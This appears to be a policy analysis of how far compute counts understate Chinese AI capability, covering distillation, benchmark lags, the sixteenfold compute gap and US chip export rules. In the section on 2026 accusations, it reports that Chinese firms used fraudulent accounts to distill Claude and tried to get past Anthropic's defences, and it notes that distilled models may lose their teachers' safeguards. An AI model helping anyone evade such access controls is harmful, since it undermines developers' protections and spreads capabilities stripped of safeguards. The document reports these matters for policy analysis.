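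DeepSeek-V3 shows how much an efficient follower borrows from other developers. Barnett found that V3 used 17 of the innovations he studied, and DeepSeek had developed only 5 of them. He thinks the true share is probably lower, because developers tend to cite their own work.

American companies borrow from China too. In March 2026 Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, released a model called Composer 2. After developers noticed a reference to Kimi in the model's identifier, a co-founder admitted that Anysphere had built it on Kimi K2.5, a model published by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anysphere later said that the base model accounted for about a quarter of the compute and its own training for the rest. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) cites this as a case of Americans distilling a Chinese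 model, but Anysphere's method was more direct than distillation, since it took Moonshot's parameters and continued training them.

Because DeepSeek is more open than OpenAI, American companies can learn about Chinese methods more easily than Chinese companies can learn about American ones. American companies also have more compute with which to use what they learn. A state that publishes an efficient method keeps its advantage only until its rivals have verified the method and completed another training run, which Ho assumes would take about three months. If the state kept the method secret, its advantage would last longer, and treaty inspectors would be less likely to know about the method.

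Economists find that firms gain modestly from their competitors' research. In one study that Ho cites, a firm's market value rose by 2–3% when other firms working on similar technology raised their research spending by 10%. Market value is a loose guide to efficiency, so this is weak evidence. The budgets of the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu are more direct evidence. Both use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, so copying has not removed their need for research. Ho doubts that copying helps followers much more than leaders, or that it could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

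### How distillation works

Distillation lets a follower benefit from compute that someone else has already used. A developer trains a weaker model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Google researchers introduced the technique for image and speech recognition in 2015. In its original form, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible output. A developer who uses another company's model over the internet usually sees only the finished text, so the student learns from that instead. Strictly speaking, this is training on synthetic data, but most people now call it distillation too.

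The developer collects the teacher's answers to chosen questions, discards the bad ones, and trains the student to predict the remaining text. In November 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from o1 and translating them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The case comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method's appeal was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

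CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from an American think tank, describes how a strong model can do more than supply answers. A developer can also use it to remove errors from training data or to grade a student model's attempts during reinforcement learning. A simple program can check a sum, but judging whether a large piece of software has been correctly translated into another programming language takes a very capable model. This work runs on the chips that serve the teacher, which may be in another country, so an inspector who counted the follower's training operations would see only the student's final training.

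### What distillation saves

The clearest public measurements come from the models DeepSeek made by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's answers. The table compares their scores on AIME, MATH (competition mathematics problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
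| Qwen, distilled | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, distilled | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The size of the saving depends on the test. Ho estimates that a distilled Qwen model needed several times less pre-training compute than an ordinary model to reach the same GPQA score, and at least hundreds of times less to reach the same MATH score. R1 answered almost every MATH question correctly, and the 7-billion-parameter student came within five points of it, but the same student was 24 points behind on AIME. A state interested in one narrow skill might therefore save far more than a state that wanted a model with R1's full range. Either state would still need a pre-trained base model. Alibaba had already pre-trained Qwen2.5, but a state without such a model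 would have to train or download one.

Evidence on broader ability is weaker. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, used distillation to train Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Ho treats sixfold as an upper limit on distillation's contribution because Olmo 3 also used other methods. His other example is OpenAI's small models, which probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although some tests show a much larger difference. Savings in tokens or parameters do not translate exactly into savings in compute, so Ho claims only that the examples weakly suggest a several-fold gain across a broad range of skills.

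Distillation also works less well as the student shrinks. Ho would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad set of capabilities. Distilled models may do better on standard tests than in ordinary use, and OpenAI's small models are often weak at recalling facts. Ho also cites Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute, who argues that a model usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well in many settings, because it has to learn from its own mistakes. A follower therefore still needs the chips and software to run that training itself.

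### The accusations of 2026

American companies repeatedly accused Chinese developers in 2026 of distilling their models without permission. In February, OpenAI told a committee of the House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect outputs, Just Security reports. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. By October, Anthropic was accusing seven companies, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). It attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, and more than 12 million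 in two weeks of July to DeepSeek.

At Lambert's rough figure of 10,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba would have collected about 1.5 trillion tokens. That is around 350 times as much text as DeepSeek used to distill R1 into smaller models, and a tenth of what it used to pre-train V3. This is only an upper guess at the training data, because Alibaba could have discarded many of the answers, and Anthropic also says that Alibaba used Claude for other work. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would be about 1.5 billion tokens, a third of the text used to train the distilled Qwen models.

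The US government took up the companies' complaint in April, when the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" campaigns. Michael Kratsios, its science and technology adviser, said the campaigns allowed foreign developers to release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory about six Chinese companies. CyberScoop quotes the advisory's claim that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

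China's Ministry of Commerce answered the next day that the accusations had no factual or legal basis. According to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*, the ministry calls distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use. It accuses Washington of trying to preserve a monopoly on computing power and of a double standard, because American developers have themselves reported distilling Chinese models. The Foreign Ministry attributed China's progress to self-reliance, and Moonshot has denied that it developed its models through distillation. Chen and Zhang (2026) report in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Tian Feng, a former head of research at the Chinese company SenseTime, described Anthropic's claims as an attempt to "kick away the ladder".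 Anthropic later put SenseTime on its list of seven.

The ministry's statement mostly defends the practice, and the Reuters documents confirm that Chinese researchers and companies use the outputs of American models in training. The scale is harder to verify. Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions, but it competes with the companies it accuses and supports restrictions on selling them chips. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that nobody has independently published the server logs, account records or training data that would show that the alleged campaigns took place.

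Some support comes from a study led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which Cheung (2026) describes in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*. In their tests, Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 answered that OpenAI had created it. However, a model can pick up statements like these from chatbot conversations posted on the web, even if its developer never used another company's model.

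### How much of Chinese progress distillation explains

Proof that Chinese companies distill American models would not show how much they gain from it. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, and also credited engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the primary factor. Cheung, a critic of the Chinese companies, calls its role important but "not decisive".

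Measuring the gain from distillation directly would mean training the same large model twice, once with distilled data and once without. CNAS estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders have neither the data nor the base model. Comparing finished models is also inconclusive. Chinese models come closer to American ones on programming tests than on abstract puzzles, perhaps because programming skill is easier to distill or because Chinese companies put more effort into programming.

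CNAS instead argues that the companies are technically skilled and compete fiercely, so investing this much in distillation for no benefit would be a remarkable mistake. This is reasonable evidence that distillation is worth more than it costs. But subscriptions and accounts are cheap compared with training a model, so even a modest gain could justify them.

DeepSeek-V3 needed an eleventh of Llama 3.1 405B's training operations because it used far fewer parameters for each token. Training on another model's answers, known as distillation, could not have produced that saving, but it could still have made V3 more capable for the compute it used. The joint advisory dates Chinese distillation to at least late 2024, when DeepSeek was training V3, according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*.

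Ho thinks distillation probably narrows a tenfold compute gap several-fold but does not close it. If "several" means three to five, the follower still faces an effective gap of two- to threefold. Ho calls his estimate a weak guess and does not rule out that a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could close the rest. The estimate is of the compute a follower needs to match a leader, and how many months that equates to depends on how fast the leader is moving.

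The gain also depends on access to a good teacher model, which leading companies can restrict. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards cut distillers' data collection by 90% to 99%. It also says that Zhipu first tried to distill the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, and switched to an older model when Fable's defences proved harder to get past. Restrictions at one company may push distillers to another company's models. The news site The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot then relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their newest models, but IBTimes UK stresses that this remains unverified. CNAS also points out that once one Chinese developer has a distilled model, others can distill from it.

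### Whose capability a distilled model is

Distillation is the only one of Ho's sources that clearly helps a follower more than a leader. Original research probably favours the leader slightly, and copied methods help both. A leader gains little from training on a weaker model's answers. It can distill its own models, as the large American companies routinely do to make cheaper versions, but it has to train the teacher model first.

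Suppose state X has 16 units of compute and state Y has 1, and Y quadruples its efficiency by distilling X's models. Y can now train a model that would otherwise have taken 4 units. X cannot take that model back, and Y can copy it or use it to train other models. If the model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, it is as dangerous as one Y built without help. It may be more dangerous, since Anthropic expects illicitly distilled models to lose the safeguards of the models they were trained on. The origin of the capability doesn't matter when assessing what Y can do today.

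If X cuts off access, Y keeps its existing models, but its efficiency at building better ones falls back towards what its own researchers and published methods can achieve. Distillation also can't take Y past X, and Ho thinks only original research offers a chance of overtaking the leader. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who distilled o1 similarly warned that relying too heavily on the method could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for breakthroughs by others.

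It is hard to separate a state's own skill from capability it has borrowed. Anthropic says Alibaba collected Claude's answers and also used Claude to build software for training its own models and to advance its research on model design. If that is right, some of what looks like Alibaba's own research also depended on an American model. Any estimate of China's algorithmic efficiency in 2026 would include both skills that China would keep if it lost access to American models and help that it would lose, and nobody outside the companies has the data to tell them apart.

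## How far compute understates what efficient states can do

Outsiders cannot separate China's own skill from what it borrows, but they can estimate how far the two together make up for missing chips. The calculation compares two gaps between a leading state and a follower. The raw gap is how many times more compute the leader has. The effective gap is how many times more effective compute it has, and researchers infer it from the capability lag, the months between a capability level appearing in the leading state and appearing in the other. Then:

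undercount factor = raw gap / effective gap

A factor of 1 means the raw compute count describes the follower's position correctly. A factor of 3 means the follower does as well as a state with the leader's efficiency and three times the follower's compute.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI has the longest series of estimates of how far Chinese models lag American ones. For every day since 2023, it takes the Chinese model with the highest score so far on its capability index (ECI) and calculates how long ago the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag has averaged seven months and ranged from 4 to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which was then 14 months old.

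The lag grows by a day every day between Chinese releases. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, which was more than eight months old. On 27 January 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scored above o3 and Grok 4 but below GPT-5. By a strict comparison of scores, the lag would then be less than six months. The lag is therefore likely to be near its lowest when calculated on the day of a big Chinese release.

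For January to May 2026, Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed ones. The open models were four months behind on average. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this gap closely resembles the one between China and the United States. The four-month figure counts an open model as having caught up if it scores higher in as few as 5% of simulated reruns of the scoring. If its score has to be strictly higher, the lag is six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Six months therefore seems more accurate than four.

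Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K3, reopened the question in July 2026. In Moonshot's own results, it beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8, released seven weeks earlier, on 30 of 35 tests. The newsletter writer scaling01 (2026) noted in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that 24 of the 35 tested vision or the ability to act as an agent, and none covered hacking, biology or chemistry. K3's estimated lag also depended on the index used. It was 4.4 to 5.3 months in a preliminary ECI calculation in the same article, but 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives more weight to short programming and agent tasks.

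All these figures measure how long ago the leader had the follower's present level. scaling01 also used the trend to estimate when Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 and which was well ahead of earlier models. The estimate was March 2027, 11 months after the launch. Governments preparing for a particular capability to spread would want this estimate, but it is a forecast, and the conversion into compute needs the backward-looking figure.

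Government testers have reached similar estimates. According to NDTV, the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that a joint American and British assessment placed K3 about six months behind in hacking skills.

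### Why CAISI found a longer lag than DeepSeek

In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards agency, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) used a simpler variant of the ECI's method, which estimates a difficulty for each task but no slopes, and fitted it to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then drew one trend line through the leading American models and another through the leading Chinese ones, and the American line runs about eight months ahead.

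DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. In CAISI's tests, V4 performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The table shows where the two sets of results differ.

| Test | What it covers | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 90% | 91% | 96% |
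| FrontierScience | Expert science problems | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (held out) | Rewriting software in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |

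V4 was level with Opus 4.6 on the science and mathematics tests but 16 or 17 points behind on the two held-out tests, whose questions CAISI or the test's makers keep private. One likely reason is that developers train towards public tests, whose questions and answers also leak into the web pages that models learn from. Another reason is that DeepSeek chose which results to publish, while CAISI committed to its list of tests before seeing any scores.

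Secrecy cannot explain the whole difference, because V4 also did badly on CAISI's hacking test, which uses challenges from a public website. The hacking test, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 are also the hardest tests overall. On each of the other tests in the table, the three models score within eight points of one another, so a weaker model can look as strong as the others. A faulty setup is a less likely explanation, since CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA result when it ran the model on cloud-based chips.

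Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found the same pattern across several developers. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that he put Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. He thinks Chinese companies may be teaching to the test without realising it. His support for CAISI's result matters because CAISI answers to a government with an interest in the outcome. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* raises that concern and also disputes CAISI's finding that the gap is widening, because the Artificial Analysis index shows a roughly constant gap.

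Researchers disagree more about whether the lag is shrinking than about its current size. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* finds that the time open models take to match the first closed model has halved with each new generation. The British figures also show the lag shrinking. But Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in November that the lag might grow to nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation took effect.

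| Source | Models compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American, from 2023 | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Best open and closed, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 on a stricter rule |
| CAISI | Leading Chinese and American, to April 2026 | about 8 |
| Tveit Ihle, in Hindustan Times | Chinese and American, to spring 2026 | 4 to 6 on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |
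| UK AI Security Institute, in NDTV | Chinese open and leading closed, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 and American, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 on the ECI, 1.2 to 1.6 on Artificial Analysis |

### Why some reports find near-parity

Other widely quoted figures seem to show that China has caught up. According to MeriTalk (2026), Stanford's 2026 AI Index described the performance gap as "effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7% ahead in March. War on the Rocks traces the 2.7% to Arena, a public ranking based on human votes, where the gap was 17% in 2023. The Next Web (2026) contrasts the 2.7% with a 23-fold difference in private AI investment, which makes Chinese developers look very efficient.

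The percentage means little because an Arena score, like a chess rating, has an arbitrary starting point. The gap that March was 39 points, or 2.7% of a score of about 1,450. If Arena's operators had started the scale 1,000 points higher, the same gap would be 1.6%. On the usual chess scale, a 39-point lead means voters prefer the stronger model's answer about 56% of the time. GPT-5 led the much smaller GPT-5-mini by the same margin. Voters often ask questions that both models answer well, so their votes show little of the difference between them on hard tasks.

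The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports a similar figure from the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence in the summer of 2026. The gap had averaged 10% to 15% over the previous year. The firm cited Kimi and Zhipu's GLM-5.2, as well as the two places Chinese models had taken in the global ranking of LiveBench, another set of tests. This may well show real progress, but how many months a 6% gap represents depends on how quickly American models gained their last 6%.

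A score gap is the distance between two models on a test, and a lag is the time the leader took to cover that distance. When GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored about 17% higher on the Artificial Analysis tests, yet a Western model comparable to GLM-5.2 had come out only four months earlier. A large score gap can be a short lag when the frontier moves quickly, and a tiny gap can be a long lag when a test is nearly saturated. Of the two measures, only the lag can be converted into compute.

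### From months to compute

A follower that is T months behind can do now what the leader could do T months ago. The effective gap is therefore the growth in the leader's effective compute over that time:

effective gap = g^(T / 12)

Here g is the factor by which the effective compute of the leading developers grows each year. Suppose that they increase their training compute 5-fold a year, and that better algorithms add 3-fold, which is roughly the rate that researchers estimate from text prediction. Then g is 15, and a lag of seven months gives:

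15^(7 / 12) ≈ 4.9

If the leader has 16 times as much raw compute, the undercount factor is 16 / 4.9, or about 3.3. The choice of 16 needs justification, which follows.

The 5-fold annual growth in compute is probably a little high. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 and 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, which came out 28 months later. That works out to about 4-fold growth a year. Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-5 instead gives only 1.6-fold. At that rate, with algorithms still improving 3-fold, the undercount factor would be 6.4. The growth rate of algorithms is even less certain. The table holds compute growth at 5-fold and the raw gap at 16-fold, and varies the other two numbers. Each cell gives the effective gap, with the undercount factor in brackets.

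| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | g | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 7 months | Lag of 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold a year | 15 | 2.5 (6.5) | 4.9 (3.3) | 9.6 (1.7) |
| 6-fold a year | 30 | 3.1 (5.1) | 7.3 (2.2) | 17 (0.9) |
| 10-fold a year | 50 | 3.7 (4.3) | 9.8 (1.6) | 26 (0.6) |

Faster progress lowers the factor because each month of lag represents more compute. A factor below 1 means the raw compute count overstates what the follower can do. The top left corner, with slow algorithmic progress and a four-month lag, gives the most alarming result but assumes the shortest lag. Private tests show a lag of eight to ten months, so the right-hand side deserves at least as much weight.

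Public release dates also make the lag look shorter than it is. scaling01 points out that Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview six weeks before its launch. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead because American companies hold back their best models while Chinese ones tend to rush theirs out. A nine-month lag would reduce the factor from 3.3 to 2.1.

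A factor of 3 also doesn't require Chinese engineers to be better than American ones. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reports a median rate of catch-up progress of 16-fold a year. Suppose an ordinary follower benefits from that rate while the leaders' training compute grows 5-fold a year. To match a leader's model seven months later, the follower would need about a thirteenth of the compute the leader uses by then. Chinese developers with a sixteenth of the compute would be doing only slightly better than that, so most of their apparent efficiency would come from being second.

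### What the sixteenfold gap counts

The figure of 16 comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, and accounts of it differ. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice non-profit, describes it as the ratio of American to Chinese computing power. In ChinaTalk's fuller account, the leading American companies have access to about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, counting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

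ChinaTalk's version fits the other evidence better. National counts put the ratio of US to Chinese compute between 5 and 7, well short of 16. The customs data give a ratio of about 7. Just Security cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that puts the US share of high-end capacity at 74% and China's at 14%, a ratio of just over 5. *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips in 2025 as American companies did, and estimates that sanctions made their compute about 60% more expensive. Together those figures suggest a ratio of about 6.

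The sixteenfold gap is best read as a gap in the total compute available to leading developers, for experiments and users as well as training. It does not describe individual training runs. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max took 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the largest Chinese figure among the models it scores. Its estimate for Grok 4 is 33 times as high, though it labels both figures speculative.

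The institute starts from this gap and estimates from past trends that it should produce a lead of about 13 months. That implies a yearly growth in effective compute of:

g = 16^(12 / 13) ≈ 13

This gap of 16 is close to the 15 used above. The institute then estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 months, or half of the lead. Halving the lead in months corresponds to taking the square root of the compute gap, so the effective gap falls from 16 to 4 and the undercount factor is 4. 80,000 Hours likens distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

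The 13 months are calculated on the assumption that both countries' companies would be equally efficient without distillation. The 6.5 months that remain after subtracting the effect of distillation match the measured lag almost exactly, which leaves no room for effects from Chinese research, other ways of copying or uncounted chips. If all of those mattered, the match would be a remarkable coincidence. ChinaTalk says there is little evidence for the 6.5 months attributed to distillation, and that much of it comes from DeepSeek's own experiments. It also argues that Chinese companies gain more by following than distillation alone provides. For example, they can buy training datasets months later at a fraction of the price. If they gain more than the institute thinks but are still six or seven months behind, something else must be holding them back, perhaps weaker research.

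Other estimates of distillation's effect are similar. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft thinks the gap, which researchers put at three to six months, could almost double without it, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. ByteDance may provide a better test, because its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July 2026 that the company would not use distillation and acknowledged that this was causing it to fall behind. If ByteDance's models fall much further behind than those of Chinese rivals with similar budgets, the difference will be a rough measure of how much distillation helps.

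The undercount factor depends heavily on which raw gap a treaty uses. The table assumes a seven-month lag.

| What the raw gap counts | Raw gap | Factor if g is 15 | Factor if g is 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs with public estimates | 33 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Compute available to leading developers | 16 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| Chips supplied to each country since 2022 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| High-end capacity in each country | 5.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

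A treaty based on national compute stocks would therefore understate what China can do only slightly or not at all, on average. With fast algorithmic progress, China's stock overstates what its best models can do. A treaty that ranked states by their largest training runs would understate China's capabilities much more.

The difference probably arises because each country spreads its chips among many companies and uses, as the AI Futures Project notes. Leading American developers seem to control two to three times as large a share of their country's compute as leading Chinese developers do of theirs. That ratio is rough because the counts differ in date and coverage, but it suggests that China could shorten its lag by concentrating its chips, without increasing its national total.

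The factor also describes only the best model a state can build. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) points out that export controls affect a whole industry more than any single training run. A company with few chips can still assemble enough for one good model but struggle to run it for many users or test many ideas at once. A state with an undercount factor of 3 does not have three times as many AI agents at work as its raw compute suggests. The factor also includes the effect of any chips the raw count missed, such as the banned ones that, according to the White House, Moonshot used in Thailand to train Kimi K3.

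### Whether the pattern holds elsewhere

France has the strongest AI company in the European Union, Mistral. In Pilz and colleagues' data, the United States had 17 times as much AI supercomputing performance as the whole EU, so its lead over France alone was even larger. Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored 134.9 in Epoch AI's index, about level with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was six and a half months older. With g at 15, that lag gives an undercount factor of at least 3.9, higher than China's in any national count.

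The estimate is fragile, however. The interval around Mistral's score runs from 124.9 to 136.5, and its lower end is about the level of GPT-4, then more than two years old. Mixtral 8x22B, another Mistral model, released in April 2024, scored 121.2 in Epoch AI's later version of the index, below the 126.0 of GPT-4, released 13 months earlier. At that lag, the effective gap is about 19 and the factor for the EU as a whole falls below 1. France's best models have sometimes been closer to the frontier than one would expect from its chips, but two models are too few to derive a stable multiplier.

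Falcon-40B, which the United Arab Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute released in May 2023, shows no sign that a shortage of compute made its developers unusually efficient. It took an estimated 2.4 × 10²³ operations to train and scored 103.5. Two months later, Meta's Llama 2-13B scored 105.3 with a third less compute. That September, Alibaba's Qwen-14B scored 112.4 with about the same compute as Falcon, though some of its advantage comes from the extra four months. China also has a far larger pool of researchers than the UAE. According to 80,000 Hours, more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China. A treaty that applied China's undercount factor to every state with few chips would overestimate the capabilities of most that lack such a workforce.

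## Whether export controls widen the gap between compute and capability

Since October 2022 the US government has restricted the chips that Chinese companies can buy, which widens the raw compute gap in the undercount factor. If Chinese models had fallen behind in proportion, a compute count would be no more misleading than before, but if they kept up while the count fell, it would understate China's capability by more.

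Export controls can affect a national count in three ways. They reduce the compute that the count records, C_r. They may push laboratories to get more out of each chip, which raises algorithmic efficiency, A. They may also move work onto chips that the count misses, H, because smugglers brought them in or because Chinese companies rent them in another country. Effective compute is then A × (C_r + H), and dividing it by the recorded figure gives:

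measured efficiency = A × (1 + H / C_r)

Suppose export controls cut state Y's compute from one unit to half a unit, and Y rents the other half abroad. Y can train the same models as before, but a count of its own chips shows only half a unit, so Y appears twice as efficient even though its algorithms have not improved. Better inspection could find the rented compute, but counting chips cannot reveal a real gain in algorithmic efficiency.

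### The chip rules since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export rules, issued its first limits on AI chips for China on 7 October 2022. BIS says they are meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make the ones critical for military advantage. At first a chip needed a licence only if it exceeded limits on both its own speed and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia's H800 had slower links, so the rule did not cover it. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that the October 2023 revision dropped the link test and kept the speed limit, so the rule then covered the H800. BIS also added a limit on performance density to stop buyers from avoiding the rule by combining many smaller chips.

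A ban on chip sales doesn't stop a country from using the chips it already has. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s about a year after the ban on selling them to China took effect, so a ban may take much longer to affect the models a country can build than to affect its chip purchases.

The 2023 revision also covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. BIS repeated this in May 2026 because its retreat from a later rule had left exporters unsure, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). In December 2024, BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes their aim as delaying China's advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry.

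In April 2025, the United States banned sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, and later allowed them case by case. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for a group of chips that includes the more powerful H200. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports that exporters must show that the sales do not disadvantage American buyers and must submit the chips for independent testing in the United States. The United States also charges a 25% tariff on H200s.

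Few of these chips may have reached Chinese data centres, because Beijing has effectively blocked H200 imports to help domestic chipmakers. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that many are said to be in storage in Hong Kong. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that Chinese officials made exceptions in 2026 for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. American controls therefore do not explain all of the shortfall in China's recorded stock.

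Renting computing capacity was the largest opening in the export controls. BIS had earlier advised that selling this capacity as a service fell outside its rules because the seller ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). On 16 November 2026, BIS published a rule that closed most of this opening. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that gives a Chinese-headquartered company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (about 760 H100s), according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). This measure combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. The rule took effect on 19 November, and BIS gave existing operators until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission.

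BIS now says that such rental had been illegal since 2023, a claim that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) openly mocks. If BIS were right, much of the compute behind recent Chinese models would have been illegal as well as unrecorded.

### Whether scarcity made Chinese laboratories more efficient

Nine days after DeepSeek released R1, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be accelerating Chinese progress. American companies with plenty of chips have less reason to use them efficiently, whereas DeepSeek's engineers knew they could not win by buying more. On this view, the controls led DeepSeek to develop efficient methods, and China will have both those methods and plentiful chips once it can make its own.

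The argument that export controls widen the gap depends on one company's results and on what DeepSeek would have done without the controls. V3's largest compute saving came from a mixture-of-experts design that is older than the controls, and DeepSeek's scheduling work mainly recovered speed lost to the H800's slow links between chips.

*Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports a second example. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, says Chinese laboratories have cut the compute needed for attention, the step in which a model relates each piece of text to the others, by an order of magnitude. He says they did so because they have less compute. This is a better example than the scheduling work because more efficient attention would help any developer. But it mostly saves compute when models run on long texts, and saves less in training.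 Chinese start-ups are also short of money, which would make them look for cheap methods even if Nvidia could sell to them freely.

A convincing test would separate scarcity caused by the controls from scarcity in general by comparing Chinese laboratories, before and after each rule, with laboratories of similar size that could buy any chip they could afford. France's Mistral is a possible comparison because it is short of compute and the controls on China do not apply to it. One of its 2025 models came about as close to the American frontier as Chinese models usually do, although its score was too uncertain to prove much. Estimates of individual developers' compute efficiency by Mertens and colleagues also show no consistent Chinese advantage, but they do not compare efficiency before and after the rules.

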